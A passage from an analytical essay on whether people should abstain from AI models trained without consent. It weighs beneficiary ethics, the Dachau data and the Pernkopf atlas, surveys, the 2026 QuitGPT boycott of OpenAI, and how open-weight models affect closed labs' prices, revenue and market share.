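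If a friend gives you a bicycle and you later learn that it was stolen, most people would say you should give it back, even though you did nothing wrong by accepting it. In *Should the Beneficiaries Pay?* (2015), Robert Huseby denies that merely benefiting from a harm creates a duty to compensate for it. Christian Barry and David Wiens take a middle position in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), holding that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to victims only when receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm.

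The bicycle passes that test because its owner has to walk for as long as you keep it, but a file of weights usually doesn't, because no author gets anything back when a user deletes it. A publisher who uses a free image model instead of hiring an illustrator may well be sustaining a harm, but Doctorow probably isn't when he uses a model to find repeated words in a blog post.

Butt's argument that beneficiaries owe compensation also supports a remedy other than refusing models. A user who gained something from a model could pay authors and keep the model. Deleting it gives up the gain without making any author better off. The user could give to a fund for writers or illustrators, but would have to guess the amount and the recipients, because the weights don't record whose work helped.

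### Data from unethical experiments

Medical researchers have faced a similar question about data that can't be returned. In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp immersed prisoners in ice water, killing dozens, to find out how long German airmen could survive in a cold sea. In the 1980s the American physiologist Robert Pozos wanted to use the results to improve the treatment of hypothermia. Robert Berger, a surgeon, examined the surviving records in 1990 and concluded that the experiments were too badly conducted and the reports too unreliable to be of any use.

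Defenders of using unethically obtained data generally require that the results be sound, that they serve an important purpose such as saving lives, that researchers have no ethical way to get the same knowledge, and that anyone who uses the results say where they came from. Henry Beecher, the doctor who exposed unethical experiments in American hospitals in 1966, thought journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained results even when they were valuable. He compared this to courts excluding illegally obtained evidence.

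Surgeons still have to decide whether to use Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas, whose artists drew some of the pictures from the bodies of people the Nazis had executed. Its drawings of nerves are unusually detailed. In 2017 Rabbi Joseph Polak advised that a surgeon may consult them to help a patient, as long as people are told what the drawings are.

Training on a novel without consent is a much smaller wrong than murder, so using the result should take much less to justify. The conditions still help distinguish between uses of a model. A clinic with no interpreter has a good case for using a local model to translate for patients. Checking a blog for typos is harder to defend as necessary, since people managed it before language models existed. Doctorow also did not tell readers which model he used, though he could easily do so.

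The medical comparison makes using AI harder to defend in two ways. First, Beecher wanted to remove an incentive from researchers who were still working, and AI developers are still working too. Second, some authors have already stated their wishes. *Don't train your model on my novel* found that a sizeable minority of recent books have a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but developers who train on those books cannot plausibly claim that the authors would not have minded.

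The comparison also supports a reply Doctorow could make, that running a finished model takes nothing more from anyone. Reading the data from the Dachau freezing experiments does not subject anyone to them again, and Goetze likewise holds that the theft happens during training.

### AI vegans and other abstainers

Georgia Tech's 2025 article *AI Veganism* compares people who abstain from AI to vegans. AI vegans object to the treatment of creators and to the electricity and water that AI uses, and they fear that it will make them lazy or worse at thinking. These reasons resemble the ones vegans commonly cite, which are the treatment of animals, the environment and their own health. People usually get over their unease about a new technology as it becomes familiar, but familiarity does not remove AI vegans' reasons for abstaining.

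Vegans disagree about eating animal products that would otherwise go to waste. Some will eat meat from a supermarket's bin because doing so pays nobody and creates no demand. Others refuse because they do not regard animals as food. A free local model divides AI vegans in a similar way. Those who want to deny companies money and data may accept it, while those who object to how it was made will not.

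In *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic programmer gives reasons of both kinds. The essay credits its first argument to *Against Vibes Part 2* by Bowman (2026), who sympathises with refusal but finds the usual objections, including copyright, too simple. The argument is that using a company's model adds to the company's power, because "mere usage signals to the corporations that their products are desired". The programmer admits that this does not cover open models trained on consented data, but would probably refuse those too, partly because of the influence on colleagues. A colleague who sees a careful person using such a model may conclude that language models are useful and pay a closed lab 200 dollars. Doctorow's public account of his typo checker could have the same effect on his readers.

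Other people refuse only some uses of AI. An interviewee in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of people on decentralised social networks, avoids generating images because artists will probably suffer most. *Note on "AI"*, a personal blog post, lists "stolen content" and the prejudices that models reproduce among several reasons for not writing with AI.

### What surveys show

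Many more people object to AI training without consent than abstain from using the resulting models. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI). Ninety per cent of the public and 64 per cent of the practitioners opposed letting companies train without consent, while 4 per cent of the public and 31 per cent of the practitioners were in favour.

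Loakman and Lin present this as a result about copyrighted material, but the question did not mention copyright. It asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without "explicit informed consent". That covers a teenager's posts as well as a novelist's books, and some respondents may have been thinking about privacy. The sample was also unrepresentative. The researchers recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe. The gap between 90 and 4 per cent is too wide to dismiss, but the 90 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of European opinion.

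More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots in their free time, so if 90 per cent opposed the practice, at least 40 per cent both opposed it and used chatbots. The survey had no question on whether people should refuse the resulting models, or whether free weights would make a difference. Loakman and Lin speculate that rights-holders would be more willing to license their work to models that anyone can use for free. If so, some of the opposition is to companies profiting and would soften if the model were free.

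Ethical concerns are one reason some scientists don't use AI coding tools. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 scientists who program for their research, nearly all in the United States. They asked those who had never tried the tools, or had stopped using them, to explain why. Of the 210 who answered in writing, 45 raised ethical concerns, 45 wanted to rely on their own skills, and almost as many had no need for the tools.

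Of the ethical answers, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 mentioned the conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models, with some mentioning both. So at most 24 of the 210, or about 11 per cent, could have objected to the training, and the true number is probably lower. A small local model would partly satisfy the environmental objectors, but not someone who wrote that training "is basically theft". As with the other survey, the researchers used a convenience sample, so the proportions may not hold for scientists in general.

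### Copyright and what authors get back

Some opponents of refusal think copyright is itself unjust. Goetze cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who calls online restrictions on sharing and remixing "silly" and thinks they protect large companies more than artists. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* makes a related case against British newspapers that want AI companies to pay for their articles. Doctorow had the same worry about film studios. Copyhype, which sides with rights-holders, replies that nobody expects engineers, chipmakers or power companies to supply AI developers for free, and asks why only authors should lose the right to negotiate.

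This criticism of copyright weakens Goetze's use of Locke, which treats a picture as property, much more than it weakens the argument from consent. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, takes consent, credit and fair pay seriously but questions whether copyright is the right tool for securing them. Someone could want to abolish copyright and still think that a developer should ask an illustrator before building a machine to do her job.

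The harder objection for abstainers is that authors get nothing when a reader refuses a free model. The developer loses no sale, and the authors' books stay in the training data. Abstainers can answer that they refuse out of respect for what the authors wanted, not to compensate them. A decent person would likewise leave a stranger's stolen diary unread if somebody posted it online, even though this would not return the diary or stop others from reading it. Respect is a good reason to abstain, but it is not a harm-reduction reason, because the author or diarist may be no better off. It can also give way when the need is great enough, as it did for the surgeons with their atlas.

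## The case for boycotting closed labs, and what the 2026 boycott did

Boycotters want a company to change its conduct or lose some of its power. Both depend on how others react, and a boycott can fail at both. By contrast, people who refuse every model out of respect for authors achieve their aim as soon as they stop using the models. Boycotters also don't have to object to the training data. QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, was mostly about political donations and government contracts.

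### How boycotts work

The most direct way to hurt a company is to take away its revenue. A customer who cancels ChatGPT's 20-dollar monthly plan costs OpenAI 240 dollars a year. Losing a free user can also reduce revenue now that OpenAI sells advertising. Similarweb, which estimates website visits and app use, puts the share of ChatGPT responses with ads at about 26 per cent in *AI Search Stats 2026*. Before OpenAI sold ads, losing a free user may have saved it money, because free users paid nothing and answering their questions cost something.

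A boycott can also damage a company's reputation, which may put off new customers even if few existing ones leave. It can worry investors, who treat user numbers as a sign of future income, and staff, who can often find work at a rival. It also lets people take a public stand, however the company responds.

How much revenue a boycott takes from a lab depends heavily on whether users have a substitute, because few people will give up a tool they rely on at work. A blogger who checks for typos could switch to a local model, but a programmer who wants the strongest tools will usually end up with another closed lab. Investors are unlikely to worry until large numbers of users leave. People don't need a substitute to damage a lab's reputation or take a public stand. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can still criticise OpenAI, and someone who gives up chatbots altogether may make a clearer statement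 than someone who switches.

### Bowman's duty to deny the industry power

William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, published his case for boycotting the industry in March 2026, after rejecting most of the usual objections to generative AI. He argues that using electricity is not harmful in itself, and that one person's questions do not cause anyone to build a data centre. He doubts that training infringes copyright, and he thinks copyright is itself harmful because it gives one person a monopoly that lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Like other attacks on copyright, this does not address the complaint about consent. He also argues that an individual who uses a chatbot probably puts nobody out of work, and that employers are responsible for the dismissals they make.

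Bowman accepts only the argument about power. He thinks the AI industry is moving power from workers to the owners of capital and using it harmfully, for example by taking scarce water for data centres. He concludes that people have a duty to deny the industry power. He tries to do this by teaching people what the models can and cannot do, pressing for restrictions at his university, using countermeasures against AI training, and largely refusing to pay, though he has spent ten dollars on experiments. He has "no qualms about using local models", but the ones he has used were little more than toys.

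Bowman holds that people must avoid causing harm whenever they have a harmless option, that no amount of pleasure makes up for a harm, and that nobody can weigh one harm against another. If every option does some harm, his theory provides no way to choose. He therefore does not, and could not, recommend local models as a lesser evil. He can be at ease with a local model only if using it does no harm at all, which is a stronger claim than a harm-reduction argument needs.

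He also doubts that cancelling a subscription has any direct effect. He argues that investors and lenders were keeping the industry going, and that many subscriptions cost more to serve than they brought in. Even if everyone on earth boycotted the industry, he says, it would have as much power as before. He expects more from indirect effects, because a refusal can start a conversation and change somebody's mind.

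The claim about a worldwide boycott is hard to believe. Investors fund AI companies because they expect customers, and they would stop if the customers disappeared. The revenue is also no longer small. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year.

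Bowman partly corrected himself in an addendum, which concedes that usage figures may attract investment. He calls this "a pretty compelling argument" and suspects it is why he instinctively avoids the products. The argument also counts against his free use, as a faculty member, of some of the closed labs' professional models. He regards the small cost to the companies as a bonus, but free users still add to the figures that companies show investors.

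### QuitGPT

QuitGPT asked people to leave one company, OpenAI. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* dates the start of the campaign to January 2026. The main grievance was political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against regulating AI. Supporters also objected to OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and to the US immigration service's use of a screening tool built on ChatGPT.

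The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of the boycott, argued in the *Guardian* that boycotts succeed when they are "narrow and easy", meaning they have a clear target and good alternatives. His examples were the boycotts of Nestlé from 1977 and of Bud Light in 2023. Bud Light drinkers could pick another beer from the same shelf, and sales fell sharply. The Nestlé boycott, over the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, took seven years to win an agreement from the company. On LinkedIn, Bregman also cited the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, which was narrow but not easy, since Black residents of the city walked or shared cars for more than a year.

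Research on boycotts gives Bregman some support. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already declined. OpenAI was vulnerable on the second count. In the year to January 2026, ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent (Fortune, 2026).

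Other research is less encouraging. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) examines sales of Goya, an American food brand, after its chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Calls for a boycott dominated social media, but sales rose by 22 per cent because Trump's supporters bought more. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

OpenAI gave the campaign a much bigger story on Friday 27 February, when it announced a deal that would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT in the Pentagon's classified systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic had fallen out with the government over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bregman had put the number of boycotters at over 700,000 shortly before the deal, and within days of it the campaign was claiming 2.5 million.

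Those figures count people who signed on to the boycott, not cancelled accounts. A signature does not show whether the person had a paid plan, a free one or no account, or whether they followed through. Reports also vary in saying that signers had "joined" or had "pledged to cancel". Everything-PR repeated the old figure of 700,000 in June, which suggests that the number was either out of date or limited to a narrower group.

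ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so the 2.5 million signers were equal to about 0.28 per cent of its users. Alberto imagines a much worse case for OpenAI, in which 10 million people leave and 5 per cent of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose about 10 million dollars a month, which over a year is 0.4 per cent of the 30 billion dollars it aimed to earn in 2026. The signers' largest possible effect, if all 2.5 million had been paying 20 dollars a month and had cancelled, was a loss of 600 million dollars a year, or 2 per cent of the target.

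OpenAI kept the contract but made some concessions, too soon for lost revenue to explain them. Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract so that the government could not use the systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also urged the government to reverse its exclusion of Anthropic. The boycotters can claim some of the credit for the amendment, as can everyone else who criticised the deal that weekend.

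### How long the effect lasted

The best evidence on the first few days comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on the Saturday compared with the previous day. From Saturday to Tuesday, they averaged three times the previous month's level. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on the Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

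The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. American daily users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were still only 2 per cent below the week before. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 per cent on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Removing an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so the 295 per cent figure, which many news reports repeated, is weak evidence of lost revenue.

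ChatGPT uninstalls were still unusually high in March, at 413 per cent above March 2025, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism. In April they were 132 per cent higher than a year earlier. But ChatGPT also had more users by then. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* puts growth in monthly users at 168 per cent in January and 78 per cent in April. If those figures are also year-on-year, uninstalls per user in April were only about 30 per cent higher than in April 2025.

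The boycott may have contributed to the slowdown in growth, but the slowdown had started earlier. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The campaign was still going in June, when Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) described it as a youth-led movement that was gaining attention as OpenAI considered a stock market listing.

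By autumn, ChatGPT had regained whatever traffic it lost. 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026), a Chinese report of Similarweb's figures, gives about 6.0 billion visits to the ChatGPT website in October, the most in a year, after lows of about 5.4 billion in February and June. The rise since February looks larger than it was because February is a short month. Visits per day were about 193 million in February, 180 million in June and 194 million in October. The June dip might reflect the boycott, but students also start their holidays then.

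Claude's gains lasted better than Goya's. Visits to its website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). They levelled off at about 950 million over the summer, then reached 1.25 billion in October. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25 to 45 per cent. Not all of this growth came from the boycott, because programmers were also taking up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in large numbers. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* dates the start of the steep rise to February, and the Pentagon deal came at the very end of that month.

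### From one closed lab to another

Claude gained more than 600 million monthly visits between January and April, while ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat over the year. Many people must therefore have started using Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

A survey from shortly before the boycott fits this. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) asked people which assistants they had used in the past six months. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4 per cent had used two or more and 52.9 per cent had used three or more. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant after using another, 11 had come from ChatGPT. The researchers recruited mainly through technology groups on Reddit, and four in five respondents used AI daily, so 82.4 per cent is certainly too high for the general public. Alberto says only about one chatbot user in five has more than one app installed.

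People who use more than one assistant, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can easily boycott one of them and just as easily return to it. In a survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 20 per cent said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25 per cent, and 14.5 per cent said they would stop using AI. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, but if these users followed through, most of the customers ChatGPT lost would go to another company.

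That company could be one that publishes its models' weights, such as China's DeepSeek. Users rated DeepSeek's assistant 3.78 out of 5, level with ChatGPT and Claude. Meta's Llama scored 2.95, the lowest of the seven assistants, but only 21 people rated it, and Awan and colleagues suspect that they disliked the difficulty of setting it up more than the model itself.

Whether the switching reduced concentration depends partly on the measure. Similarweb gives these approximate shares of worldwide visits to generative AI websites:

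| | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini | 9% | 27–28% |
| Claude | 2% | 9% |
| All three | 87% | 90% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Counting only the three companies' shares, the index fell from about 5,900 to about 3,600. That is a large fall, but American merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If Claude's extra seven points had stayed with ChatGPT, the index would still have fallen to about 4,400, so Claude's growth explains about a third of the change. Most of the rest comes from Gemini's growth, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes largely to Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones.

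Counting apps as well as websites gives a different result. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that, among six chatbots compared in September 2026, none of ChatGPT's rivals had as much as 10 per cent. 凤凰网 puts ChatGPT's lowest share on this measure at 80.42 per cent, in June, so the boycott can hardly have reduced it much. Neither measure covers companies that build Claude or GPT into their own software and pay for each use. That business brings in about 45 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and a campaign aimed at people who use chatbot apps barely affects it.

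The last row of the table matters most to someone who objects to closed labs in general. OpenAI lost share, but the three closed labs together had a slightly larger share of traffic in May 2026 than a year earlier. Some of the money also returns to the largest technology companies. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main backers.

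So whether switching to Claude worked depended on the boycotter's complaint. People who wanted to punish OpenAI for Brockman's donations got what they wanted. Those who objected to any military use of AI got less, because Claude had been in the Pentagon's classified systems until Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Switching did nothing for people who object to keeping weights private or training on books without permission, because Anthropic has done both.

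A wider boycott would avoid just moving customers from one closed lab to another. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the labs admit to building something dangerous and have no adequate plan for controlling it. He is proposing a boycott rather than a general refusal, because he would end it once the companies could show that their systems were reliable. Switching to an open-weight model would not satisfy him, because he considers language models as such too erratic to trust.

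Marcus's boycott is neither narrow nor easy by Bregman's standard. It has dozens of targets, and anyone who joins has to give up a tool that many people now use at work. In October, the first full month after Marcus's call, visits to ChatGPT hardly changed and visits to Claude rose by nearly a quarter.

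## Whether open-weight models weaken closed labs

Supporters of open-weight models assume that using and releasing them takes power away from closed labs. A lab can be powerful in at least five ways: by collecting most of the customers' money, setting its own prices, having the most capable models, controlling the computers everyone needs, or influencing governments. There is strong evidence that open-weight models weaken closed labs' control over the price of older capabilities, and fairly good evidence that they reduce closed labs' share of usage among programmers. The evidence that they reduce closed labs' revenue or political influence is weak, and the evidence on control of computers mostly suggests the opposite effect.

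### The capability lead

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rates models on an index that combines nine difficult tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. In its November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 46 points. The top closed models were still about 11 to 12 points ahead in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 came second among open-weight models with 35 points, about as far behind Kimi as Kimi was behind the closed leaders. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, small enough to run on a powerful home computer, scored 20.

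The size of the gap depends heavily on when one measures it. It was 6 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 to the closed leader's 58 when it appeared in October. Anthropic and Google then released stronger models, and the gap is now 12 points. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3-point gap, because it comes from a revised index that lowered Kimi's own score from 55 to 46. Still, the pattern is familiar. An open-weight developer nearly catches up, and the next closed release widens the gap again.

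Measuring the gap in time avoids the problem of changing scales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts the lag at 2.2 to 9.8 months over the years. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that open models took 27 weeks to catch up on a test of graduate-level science in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025. These measures differ, but together they suggest that the lag shrank quickly until 2025 and has changed little since.

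Public tests may also understate the closed labs' lead. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a newsletter article from March 2026, argues that many of the closed labs' most impressive improvements do not show up on these tests. So there is good evidence that open-weight models follow closely, but none that they have caught up. A four-month lag hardly matters to someone checking a blog for typos, but it matters a great deal to companies that pay for the newest model because it can do work that a model from a few months earlier could not.

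### A third of the work for four per cent of the money

Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about four per cent of the money. Mozilla made the same claim when it published its report on open-source AI in July. The two figures appear to come from different studies of the same website.

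That website is OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models through a single account. The four per cent matches Nagle and Yue's finding that open models earned 4.18 per cent of revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. But in the same data, open models processed 20.67 per cent of the tokens, about a fifth rather than a third. The one-third figure probably comes from a larger OpenRouter dataset of 100 trillion tokens, which Mozilla analysed, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. Business Standard (2026) also puts the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at nearly one third. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's report too, but gives 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue, which match Nagle and Yue's figures.

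Combining the two studies makes open models look cheaper than they were. If open models processed a fifth of the tokens for 4 per cent of the money, a token from an open model cost about a sixth as much as one from a closed model. If they had processed a third of the tokens for the same share of the money, it would have cost a twelfth as much.

Neither study covers all the world's AI work. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market for direct access to language models. That market excludes chatbot subscriptions, as well as local models, whose use nobody can count reliably. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, because some models use more of them for the same task. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with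 about 63 million for the median model.

The usage figures were also out of date by the time Mozilla published them. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent in July 2026. In August, eight of the ten most-used models had open weights, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese open-weight model that alarmed investors in January 2025, therefore had little effect on the labs' share in its first year, and nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026.

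If open models still cost a sixth as much per token as closed ones, and made up everything outside the four labs' 23 per cent of tokens, the labs would have collected about 64 per cent of the money spent on OpenRouter in July 2026. Closed models earned far more in 2025, at 96 per cent. This estimate is rough, because prices have changed and some of the other models were closed too.

Even so, the four labs processed 13.19 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in July 2026, nearly forty times as many as in January 2025. Their share had shrunk, but the market had grown more than a hundredfold. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year. In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent used only closed ones.

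Open-weight models have clearly taken usage from closed labs on OpenRouter, and probably a share of the revenue there. The labs' total income has kept growing, though it might have grown faster without open models. A harm-reduction argument depends on that difference, but market shares are not enough to determine it.

### Savings that customers did not make

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use on OpenRouter and looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored better on a standard test. When they found one, they calculated the difference in cost if all of the closed model's usage had moved to it.

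Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science, by 75 per cent to 67, and on programming, by 52 to 46. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue repeated the exercise with four tests and three ways of choosing among suitable open models: the best performer, the cheapest and the best value. The savings ranged from 57 to 80 per cent of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6 per cent. They estimated the 2025 market at $35.1 billion, so the median gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Since customers' spending is the labs' revenue, a supporter of open models could read this as the amount closed labs stood to lose.

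But customers did not switch, and Nagle and Yue estimate that open models were saving their existing users only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion a year. That is how much more those users would have paid if open models had disappeared and they had moved to the cheapest closed model of similar quality. It is at most a twentieth of the unrealised savings, and it excludes any price cuts closed labs had already made because open models existed.

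The $24.8 billion is uncertain. Nagle and Yue reached it by scaling up spending on OpenRouter about 190 times and assuming that customers elsewhere behave the same way. They also kept closed labs' prices fixed, although a lab that was losing most of its customers would presumably lower them. Customers could also have made some of the savings by switching to cheaper closed models.

Customers may also have had good reasons to stay with closed labs. Standard tests can miss reliability and safety, and a company that has tuned its software to one model has to pay programmers to move it to another. A bank may want a supplier it can sue. Nagle and Yue met people who mistakenly believed that a Chinese model would send their data to China even when run on their own computers. Supporters of open models could correct that belief, but could do little about a bank's need for someone to sue.

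Some customers switch when the savings are large enough. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The sharp rise in open models' usage during 2026 suggests that others have done the same, though new users could also explain the increase.

### How free weights lower prices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In September 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

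A cheap open model also limits what a closed lab can charge, because customers will pay extra only for what the closed model does better. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a believable alternative restrains a closed lab's prices even if nobody uses it. In that case, the lab's prices fall but its market share stays the same.

More often, the lab keeps some customers and loses others. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that people who get little value from AI will take the cheap open model and those who get a lot will stay with the premium one. The lab's best response is to cut prices for people in between, who might otherwise leave. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, describes a similar market, in which closed labs can still charge more for important work.

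Suppose a lab sells 100 units of usage at $10 each and takes in $1,000. An open model appears at $1, and the lab cuts its price to $5. Its customers double their usage to 200 units, so it still takes in $1,000. New users, who could not have afforded $10, buy 300 units of the open model for $300. The lab's share of usage has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent, but it still collects 77 per cent of the revenue. Its profit falls, because serving 200 units costs more than serving 100.

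The doubling of usage in this invented example is roughly realistic. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that usage rises by slightly more than 10 per cent when the price falls by 10 per cent, so a price cut leaves revenue roughly unchanged. They call the estimate preliminary, and it covers only the short run.

The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years before Mozilla's report and about $0.40 when the report appeared. According to Business Standard, Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models, saying that Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced the rest of the market to respond. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) likewise finds that closed labs cut prices after each major open release. It also finds that market concentration fell from 4,558 to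 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which still counts as highly concentrated.

Open models probably caused part of the fall in prices, but better chips and competition between closed labs also lowered them. A price cut that follows an open release might have happened anyway. Nagle and Yue looked at a single summer and found that prices within each family of models barely changed.

The price of the best models has fallen much less. These are list prices per million tokens, for text going in and text coming out, as Taboga and Willison report them:

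| | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1: $0.55 and $2.19 | OpenAI o1-preview: $15 and $60 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3: $3 and $15 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 and $30; Claude Fable 5: $10 and $50 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: $2 and $10 | GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 and $10; Claude Opus 5.5: $4 and $20 |

DeepSeek R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as its closed rival. By October 2026, the strongest open-weight developer was charging the same as one of OpenAI's models and half as much as Anthropic's best general model. Developers of open models can also raise prices, as DeepSeek did in August when it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such rise Mozilla recorded. Other companies can undercut such an increase by hosting the same weights, unless the licence stops them. Closed labs therefore still have considerable freedom to set prices for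 the current best models, although open weights have made earlier leading models cheap for everyone.

### Chips, clouds and tools

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argues that publishing a model does little to reduce concentration, because a few large companies control what people need to build and run one. Developers train on Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's software, often in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Even the free programming tools, such as PyTorch, began inside companies like Meta and suit the way those companies work. The paper also argues that companies often use the word "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. The later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that talk of openness draws attention away from the industry's concentration.

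Events since then mostly support them on chips. When investors noticed DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent in a day, because a model that was cheap to train and run seemed to mean the industry would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. This does not prove that open models increased demand for chips, but they did not reduce it.

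Cloud companies are a more mixed case. Closed labs sell their models themselves or through a few large partners, while Artificial Analysis lists about 19 companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many are smaller firms that could not otherwise sell a leading model. Customers who prefer a familiar cloud may still pay a company that has invested in a closed lab. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google's parent company in Anthropic. Google is also a closed lab, so customers who rent its computers to run Kimi are paying a closed lab directly.

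Whether this counts against open-weight models depends on what a person wants to achieve. If they want OpenAI and Anthropic to have less money, they may not mind Nvidia having more. But if they object to a handful of companies controlling an important technology, they gain little when money moves from one of those companies to another.

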